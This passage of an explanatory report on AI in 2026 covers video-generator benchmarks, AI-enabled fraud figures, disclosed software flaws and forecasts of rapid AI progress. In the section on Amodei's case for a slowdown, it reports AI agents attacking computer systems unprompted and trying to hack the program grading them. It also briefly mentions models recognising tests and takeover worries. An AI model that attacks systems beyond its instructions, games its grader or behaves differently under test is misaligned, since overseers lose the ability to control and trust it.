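| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |

The open model Wan 2.2 did much worse than Kling 2.5 in the third-person view but much better in the first-person view. Zhang and colleagues suggest that commercial developers may focus on cinematic quality, which helps less in a first-person view, where the camera moves a lot and objects have to stay consistent.

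These rates apply to scenes chosen for their physics. A clip of someone talking to the camera offers fewer chances for an error. The reviewers could also play clips in slow motion. They reviewed only generated clips, so the study doesn't show how often they would have reported an error in real footage. The test did not include Seedance 2.0 or Kling 3.0.

In a second experiment, 16 untrained viewers watched a mix of real and generated clips and judged whether each looked physically realistic. The team had chosen generated clips that contained clear errors. Viewers judged real clips realistic more often than generated ones, by 25 to 37 percentage points for third-person clips, depending on the model, and by 48 to 62 points for first-person clips.

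Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary people readily detect these errors, but the third-person results are weaker than that suggests. If viewers accepted 90% of the real clips, they also accepted 53% to 65% of the faulty ones. This helps explain how a generator can make physical mistakes that careful reviewers find in most clips and still fool many casual viewers.

AI models were worse at finding errors than the untrained viewers. For the best of the ten models the team tested, the same difference was 19 points for third-person clips and 10 points for first-person clips. Gemini 3 Pro missed about three-quarters of the faulty third-person clips and nine-tenths of the faulty first-person clips. Researchers often use AI models to score generated video because human reviewers are expensive, but models that miss errors make the generators look better than they are.

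### Scoring a video by its progress and its rule-breaking

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) also used an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, but gave it a detailed checklist for each task. The benchmark has 27 tasks and 810 problems. For each problem, the generator receives an instruction and a realistic picture as the first frame. In one, an open beach bag stands on a table with sunscreen, a rolled towel, an open parasol and a full glass of lemonade around it. The video should show the sunscreen and towel going into the bag while the parasol and lemonade stay where they are.

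The score combines progress towards the goal with how well the video keeps the rules:

score = C × average of 1/(x + 1) over all the rules

C is 1 if the video completes the task, 0.5 if it partly completes it and 0 if it fails. For each rule, x is the number of times the video breaks it. A rule counts as 1 if it is never broken, 0.5 if broken once and 0.25 if broken three times.

The maze task has five rules. The maze must not change, the car must not pass through walls, it must move continuously with no extra cars, it must turn at junctions, and it must stop on the red goal. The table applies the formula to four possible videos.

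| Video | C | Rules broken | Average for the rules | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car never moves | 0 | No turns, goal not reached | 0.8 | 0 |
| The car drives correctly halfway and stops | 0.5 | Goal not reached | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The car reaches the goal, but a second car appears once | 1 | Extra car | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The car reaches the goal without any errors | 1 | None | 1 | 1 |

A nearly static video breaks few physical rules, because a car that stays still can't hit a wall. The benchmark multiplies the two parts of the score, so the first video gets zero. Averaging them would give it 0.4 even though almost nothing moves.

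He and colleagues report the scores multiplied by 100. They also give the share of videos that completed the task without breaking any rule.

| Model | Score | Completed with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | 14.0% |
| MiniMax H3 | 44.4 | 12.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 44.0 | 9.5% |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 | 6.2% |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 5.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 21.6 | 2.3% |

A model that stopped halfway through every problem, like the second car in the example, would score 45 without solving any of them, so Seedance 2.0's score of 51.0 does not mean that it solved half the problems.

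People solved 97.1% of the problems, but they didn't have to make a video. The participants, all students with a computer science background, drew a path on the picture or described their solution aloud, and passed if it was largely correct. Their score shows that the problems are easy to understand, but it exaggerates how far behind the generators are. The videos were judged more strictly, and one could fail over a single flaw that had little to do with the solution.

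Small differences between models mean little, because the AI judge agreed with people about which of two videos was better 73% of the time, and He and colleagues tested the models on only half of the problems. MiniMax H3 and Kling 3.0 are therefore practically level. The 19-point gap between Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0 is more likely to reflect a real difference. Veo did reasonably well at arranging and selecting objects, with 45.9, but scored only about 22 on puzzles and on tasks where events must happen in the right order.

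The choice of tasks also affects the scores. He and colleagues tried two easy examples of each proposed task on several leading generators and kept the task only if at least one generator solved an example and at least one failed. The test therefore separates models well, but its scores don't estimate how often a generator gets ordinary scenes right.

### Why generators fail even when told the solution

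He and colleagues also gave some generators a prompt that spelled out the whole solution. This helped, especially with commercial models, but only to a limited extent. The generators often failed to show what should happen even when the prompt described it, so working out the solution was not their only problem. In one clip, someone tilted a laptop with a cup lying on its lid, and the cup stayed where it was.

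Extra training can improve the results. A version of Wan 2.2 trained on a million examples with simple, abstract pictures raised its score from 21.5 to 41.2. The gain depended on how much the tasks resembled the training examples:

| Similarity of the task to the training examples | Original Wan 2.2 | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 15.3 | 55.8 |
| Partial | 17.8 | 34.9 |
| None | 29.2 | 35.4 |

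The model gained 40 points on familiar kinds of tasks but only 6 on unfamiliar ones. Its score fell from 37.0 to 25.8 on tasks that depended heavily on timing. Qwen's gains on BabyVision were similarly narrow.

### Whether later steps correct early mistakes

A diffusion model turns noise into a clip over many steps, so in principle it could correct a mistake along the way. To test this on four open models, He and colleagues converted the unfinished clip into viewable video at several points during the 40 steps and recorded which solution it showed.

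Videos very rarely changed from a wrong solution to a right one. Between steps 4 and 10, 23.1% changed from one wrong solution to another, and none were corrected. From step 20 to step 40, 90.6% stayed the same and the rest moved between wrong solutions. The published percentages fit a sample of 117 videos. If the sample was that size, the team saw only two corrections at any stage, and five cases where a right solution became wrong.

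In a video of a car in a maze, the car's path may already cross a wall after a few generation steps. Later steps sharpen the car, the carpet and the shadows, so the finished clip shows a realistic car driving through a wall. By contrast, a reasoning model that solves a maze in text can write that a path is blocked and go back to the last junction. If the early steps largely decide how a video turns out, developers might get better results by starting several clips, checking them partway through generation and finishing only the most promising.

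The finding may not apply to better models. Open models solve few of these problems, and a model can't correct a mistake if it can't find the right path. A better model, such as Seedance 2.0, might revise its solutions more often.

A demonstration by Sand.ai suggests that some newer generators can follow strict rules. The company says MAGI-2 filled in a 9×9 Sudoku in a video using only the instruction and a picture, with no language model solving the puzzle for it. The generators that Cai and colleagues tested in late 2025 had solved none. 量子位 reports that the ability appeared when Sand.ai enlarged the model from 114 billion parameters to 480 billion. But the company chose the example, and one solved puzzle could be the best of many attempts. A success rate over a hundred new puzzles would be much stronger evidence.

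### Visual appeal and physical reliability

Seedance 2.0 did best both with voters in June and on VGI-Bench, so appeal and reliability can go together, but among lower-ranked models they often didn't. At Artificial Analysis, Kling 3.0's 720p version was seven points behind Veo 3.1, well within the margin of error, yet it was 12 points ahead on VGI-Bench. Sora 2 had slightly fewer votes than Veo but scored almost five points higher on VGI-Bench. The comparison is imperfect because the voters judged clips made from text alone, while VGI-Bench starts from a picture.

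Human ratings of physics show a similar mismatch. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) had 459 people rate 2,000 clips from eight models on a five-point scale. The prompts stated the expected outcome, such as a ball reaching the edge of a table and falling off. Veo 3.1 and the open model Wan 2.2 tied for first with a score of 3.28. Veo was better with liquids and light, and Wan was slightly better with solid objects. Voters at Artificial Analysis, however, clearly preferred Veo. It was 65 points ahead of even Wan 2.6, a newer version of Wan, which means it would win about 59% of votes between them.

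Veo 3.1 scores ten points higher than Wan 2.2 on VGI-Bench, so even two tests of physical behaviour can give conflicting results. PhyGround measures whether an event looks right, while VGI-Bench measures whether a video completes a task without breaking the task's rules. PhyGround is therefore more useful to a film-maker who needs a convincing splash, and VGI-Bench to an engineer who wants to plan a robot's movements.

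MiniMax H3, the leader on SuperCLUE, also struggled to work out what should happen. In *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave it 517 tasks whose prompts left out something important. One task showed three cups made of different materials, played the sound of one falling, and required the model to show which one it was. The model succeeded on 42% of all tasks but only 27% of those that depended on sound. Random guessing would pick the right cup a third of the time, although success also required a suitable video. The model did best, at 56%, when it had to continue a video sensibly, for instance by stopping a car after a ball rolls into the road because a child might follow.

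### Videos made with code and editing software

A general-purpose model can also make a video, such as an animated chart or a geometry lesson, by writing a program that sets the position of every line in every frame. Ordinary software then draws the frames. If the video shows a maze, the walls stay in place unless the program moves them. The model can also solve a problem in text before making the video, which works far better than solving it in video for puzzles such as Sudoku.

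Models can also operate editing software. In autumn 2026 Adobe introduced an assistant that organises and assembles footage in its editing program Premiere, following instructions in ordinary language. gen-ai.news cautions that the assistant's value outside controlled demonstrations is still unclear.

These methods suit different kinds of video. A program can keep a diagram exact, but writing one that produces a believable human face is far harder than asking a video generator for the face. A science lesson could combine the two by showing a generated presenter beside a pendulum whose position in every frame comes from an equation. The pendulum would swing correctly, but the presenter might still break physical rules, for example by passing a hand through a table.

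## 2026: What visible gains imply about near-term risks

Video generators can be good enough for fraud even when they make visible errors, such as a presenter's hand passing through a table. Reported losses to AI-assisted fraud are substantial but still a small share of online crime. Visible progress is much weaker evidence about indirect risks such as hacking and automated AI research. The forecasters who shortened their timelines most sharply in November 2026 were reacting mainly to one company's internal data, which had little to do with video or everyday conversation.

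### Reported losses to AI fraud

The most detailed official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects complaints from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Losses from all the crime types in the report add up to about $20 billion, so complaints that mentioned AI account for a little over 4% of that total.

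Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million. Scammers use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently, or post generated videos of celebrities who seem to recommend a fake investment club. Investment scam victims who mentioned AI lost about $145,000 on average, compared with about $117,000 for those who didn't. This doesn't prove that AI makes a scam more profitable, since people who lost more may have looked harder into how the scam worked.

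Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. That is a small sum given how much attention these scams get. Victims usually soon learn that the relative never called, so they have a reason to suspect a cloned voice. Victims of romance or investment scams may never find out whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages.

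The FBI points out that investment scams cost over $8 billion in total, and concludes that many victims do not realise how much AI was involved. That may be true, but the difference between the two totals doesn't show it, because many of the other scams may not have used AI.

A few large cases can also dominate the figures. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. In 2025, American businesses reported $30 million in losses to email and payment fraud involving AI, across 135 complaints. A single loss the size of Arup's would have raised that total by about 80 percent.

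Many victims never report fraud, so true losses are higher than reported. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the reported total. So the $6.3 billion looks like the FBI's figure scaled up for under-reporting rather than a separate measurement of AI fraud.

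### Whether losses rose after new releases

The FBI did not count AI-related complaints before 2025, so its AI figures show no trend. An indirect test is to look at crimes that convincing fakes should make easier:

| Type of fraud | 2023 losses | 2024 losses | 2025 losses | 2025 losses with AI mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $4.57bn | $6.57bn | $8.65bn | $632m |
| Business email compromise | $2.95bn | $2.77bn | $3.05bn | $30m |
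| Confidence and romance | $653m | $672m | $929m | $19m |
| Government impersonation | $394m | $406m | $798m | $7m |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. Losses from this fraud rose by only 3% in two years, even though a cloned voice or face should help a good deal. Losses to government impersonation almost doubled in 2025, and complaints rose from 17,367 to 32,424. Only 260 of those complaints mentioned AI, so either AI played a small part in the rise or most victims didn't notice it.

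Total losses from all types of online crime rose by about 30% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Losses were already growing quickly before Veo 3 and Sora 2, and their growth did not speed up in the year the models came out. However, both models became widely available only in the second half of 2025, so any effect could easily be missed in the annual totals. Seedance 2.0 came out too late to affect these totals.

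Changes in reporting also make the comparison harder. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064, while those from all ages fell by about a third. This difference probably reflects how people file complaints, or how the FBI sorts them, more than what criminals did. The new AI category could have the same problem. If AI complaints double in the next report, part of the increase may come from victims who have learned to suspect AI.

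### Sexual deepfakes

Money is a poor measure of the harm from sexual deepfakes. In 2025 the FBI received 1,764 extortion complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of only $2.9 million. Some of those complaints will have had nothing to do with sexual images. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that fraud, blackmail and intimate images made with AI are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

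Judging by the available counts, this harm did follow improvements in the technology. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The charity may have searched harder or become better at recognising generated video, but that could hardly explain a rise of more than 250-fold. Video generators, including open models, improved greatly over the same period. Offenders can run open models on their own computers without a company's filters.

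A second case depended more on access than on quality. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Apps that did this had existed for years, but X made it available to its huge number of users, so tracking image quality alone would have given no warning. X restricted the feature in January.

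### Defences that don't require spotting the fake

People find it hard to recognise the best fakes, but several defences work later, when the money moves. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, the FBI can ask banks to freeze it. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. In one case, a city government in Oregon had sent more than $6 million to a fraudster's account. The receiving bank already knew of an earlier fraud involving that account and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the payment regardless of how convincing the fraudster's message had been.

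The FBI also contacts people who seem to be in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam. Of the 3,780 victims it reached in 2025, 78% did not yet know they were being scammed. This is another reason to expect complaints to lag well behind the crimes.

Defences also affect the statistics, because a payment that a bank blocks may never lead to a complaint. Reported losses can therefore stay flat while attempts increase. Flat losses from business email compromise could mean that AI has helped fraudsters very little, or that better checks have roughly offset its help. For direct risk, both possibilities count against the fourth step of the argument from visible progress, that ability turns into harm before society adapts. The abuse videos support that step, because there is no bank between the maker and the victim to block the harm.

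### Visible jumps as a warning

Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both treat rapid progress as a reason to act on indirect risks before serious harm occurs. Bengio's change of mind in 2023 began with systems that could pass for a person in conversation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that in four years AI went from hardly being able to program to producing most of the leading AI companies' code, while political institutions move far more slowly. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes him calling the pace a "warning sign".

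There is a good case for this view. Most forecasts of language-model benchmark scores have been too low, so someone who waits for experts to predict a dangerous ability may learn about it too late. Companies also test for dangerous abilities in private, so a visible jump may be the first evidence outsiders get. And because safeguards take time to build, starting a year late could do much more harm than starting a year early.

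But Amodei's call for a slowdown rests mostly on evidence that the public does not see in everyday use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) first argues that he believes AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps to build the next generation of AI. His second reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems without being instructed to and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

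Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast relies on observed behaviour and an assumption about how quickly ability will grow, and it can be checked by September 2027.

Amodei also thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and researchers would have learned little from studying them. Bengio agrees with him about the danger, but considered the chatbots of that time enough reason to sign the pause letter.

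In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect the leader's position. This motive is a good reason for someone else to check Amodei's evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence wrong.

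### Adoption and reliability as brakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that visible gains are a poor guide to near-term risk. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI methods improve, useful products get built and people adopt them at different speeds. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they argue that an AI system's effect on the world depends on how much control people give it.

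Reliability is a large part of their argument. A model that does a task correctly nine times in ten makes an impressive demonstration, but a hospital can't use it without checking every result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with colleagues, reports that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The February safety report describes a similar gap in programming. Agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a person about half an hour, while the best agents could already complete tasks that take several hours about half the time.

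By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems each week, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But its effects on employment and national output were still too small to stand out, so a prediction of mass unemployment based on how well ChatGPT converses would have been wrong so far.

The argument is weaker for the indirect risks that worry Amodei. Criminals don't have to satisfy regulators, insurers and staff before adopting a new tool, as a hospital does. They can also tolerate an unreliable model, because nine failed break-ins may matter little if the tenth succeeds. AI companies are unusually quick adopters too, since their staff know the tools and can use a new model the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that attackers still have to get past defenders, who also have AI, and that society can protect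 itself by strengthening those defences. For hacking, whether that works depends on whether defenders find the weaknesses before attackers do.

### The surge in disclosed software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software on its own. Partners in its Project Glasswing had been using the model to find and fix flaws before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly number before Mythos.

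These are disclosures, not attacks. Organisations usually publish a flaw so that users will install the fix, so a surge in disclosures can mean that software is becoming safer. Some of the surge may also come from organisations that searched harder because of the publicity around Mythos. But the same skill would let attackers find flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing a flaw shows them where to look on computers whose owners are slow to update. The data are good evidence that AI had become much better at finding flaws, but they provide very little evidence about the resulting harm.

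The timing supports both sides of the debate. Defenders got the new ability first, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. That happened partly because Anthropic gave its partners early access, which a less careful developer might not do. On the other hand, the surge was a major change in a dangerous ability, and ordinary conversation with a chatbot would not have revealed it.

The FBI's 2025 figures are a baseline from before Mythos. Of 3,611 complaints about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, only 16 mentioned AI. Victims rarely know how an attacker wrote the software, so even a large rise in AI use among attackers might barely change that count.

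### What the November 2026 forecasts rest on

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, holds that public demonstrations make the danger look smaller than it is. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (10 November 2026), forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather do research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

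Their main evidence was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Anthropic's internal index of model ability had been rising by about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 it rose by about 29. METR's central estimate is that growth became 1.9 times as fast, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

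METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. If m is the new speed relative to the old one and s is AI's share of the increase, the speed with AI's contribution alone is:

speed = 1 + s × (m − 1)

With m at 1.9 and s at 0.8, this gives 1.72, which matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. The result would fall to 1.45 if AI's share were 50%, or to 1.24 if the speed-up were only 1.3 times, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a guess that METR itself called very uncertain and on an estimate that outsiders can't fully check.

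Lifland and colleagues combined several ways of turning these data into a date:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
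| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several methods rely on figures from Anthropic or on estimates by AI companies' staff, who may overrate how much AI helps them. Most assume that a recent trend will continue for another year. The earliest date comes from fitting a model to the figure that had just proved it wrong. The most aggressive version of that model, which was three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November at less than 4%.

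The group's record gives reasons both to treat its forecasts with caution and to take them seriously. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July, when more data arrived. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 up to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's forecasts had hardly changed again. The same forecasters now put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario. This can be true even though measurable progress was slower than the scenario predicted, because benchmark scores and the speed of research are different quantities.

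In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety methods have improved. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical. A fast research system would cause a catastrophe only if it pursued goals its developers didn't intend and people failed to stop it.

### How closely visible and dangerous abilities move together

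Results from 2026 suggest that gains in different AI abilities are only loosely connected, so better video generation is not a reliable warning about hacking. Anthropic does not appear in any of the video rankings described earlier, yet its model set off the surge in disclosed flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 was also much better than Opus 4.5 at programming but no better at simple visual puzzles.

The connection also fails in the other direction. Someone who judged GPT-5 by conversation alone would have missed most of its gain in programming.

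Programming is the visible ability most closely connected to the indirect risks. Finding a security flaw requires reading code closely, and AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments. Software can check success in both, so the same kind of reinforcement learning can improve them. An AI that builds a working program in an afternoon is therefore some evidence about how well AI can hack. More realistic generated video is mainly evidence about forged video.

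Visible gains are still an imperfect guide to risk. A model can write good software but refuse to attack a network, or find a flaw without being able to exploit it. Developers can also train a model for or against a dangerous skill without changing how well it builds websites.

### How much one jump should change a forecast

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI is on a fast trajectory, on which dangerous abilities arrive within a few years, and an 80% chance that it is on a slower one. Then a company shows a striking new ability. The size of the update depends on how much more likely that event was on the fast trajectory:

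new odds = old odds × (chance of the jump if fast / chance of the jump if slow)

A 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the jump was three times as likely on the fast trajectory, the odds become 0.75 and the chance rises to 43% (0.75 divided by 1.75). If the jump was only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 0.30 and the chance rises to 23%.

| What happens | Ratio | New odds | Chance of the fast trajectory |
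|---|---|---|---|
| A jump that was 60% likely if fast and 20% if slow | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| A jump that was 60% likely if fast and 50% if slow | 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| The first of these jumps fails to happen | 0.5 | 0.125 | 11% |

The formula doesn't include how impressive the jump looks. By 2026 nearly everyone expected the next video generator to beat the last one on either trajectory, so its arrival should have changed their forecasts very little. METR's report on Anthropic should change a forecast a good deal if its measurement is right, because the AI Futures Project's own model had given such a speed-up a very low probability. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 leaves open that the measurement is wrong.

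The last row follows from the first, because if a jump would raise someone's estimate to 43%, its absence has to lower it, here to 11%. A person who becomes more worried after every impressive launch but never less worried after a disappointing one is making a mistake, as is a sceptic who does the opposite.

When five companies release similar video generators within a few months, they are probably using similar methods, so the five launches provide little more evidence than one. Treating them as independent jumps, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would mistakenly raise the estimate from 20% to 38%.

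Someone who believes AI is on a fast trajectory may still think harm is unlikely. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack within two years is 30% on the fast trajectory and 5% on the slow one. The overall chance starts at 10% and rises to 16% after the more surprising jump, or to 11% after the less surprising one. These numbers are illustrative, but two people who wrote down their own could see whether they disagree about the trajectory, about what the jump reveals or about how well society can defend itself.

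### Acting on incomplete evidence

Governments have to decide how to respond before these estimates settle. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report recommends no policy. Narayanan and Kapoor contributed to it, as did Hinton, who disagrees with them about how fast the danger is coming.

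One response is for developers to promise in advance to add safeguards if a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Twelve companies published or updated plans of this general kind in 2025. OpenAI's 2025 version sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, but not for how realistic a model's videos or conversation are. Its lower threshold for self-improvement is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

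Thresholds have already affected releases. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Acting without proof of danger in this way is one way out of the dilemma. But the tests are becoming less dependable. Models now recognise tests more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Most promises to act at a threshold are also voluntary, and the company that makes one usually judges whether its models have reached it.

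In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would rely less on companies' own assurances. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside each company. These measures would produce evidence about how a company trains and protects its models, which a public demonstration can't provide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for reporting by developers that gives policymakers better evidence.

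The proposed law would also limit the speed of self-improvement by making companies wait before they use a new model to build its successor. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. If a company produced a new model every 90 days and each one depended fully on the last, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 16% and a 90-day wait would double it. In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff could continue the research with the older model. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei says helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

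Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, because he thinks a pause is infeasible, would delay large benefits and might let authoritarian states take the lead. Lifland and colleagues prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They expect companies to build a superhuman AI researcher before learning how to make one safe, in which case waiting two weeks or even three months would not be enough.

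Some existing rules use a cruder signal, the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that set new records. A computation threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a model whose abilities come from better methods.
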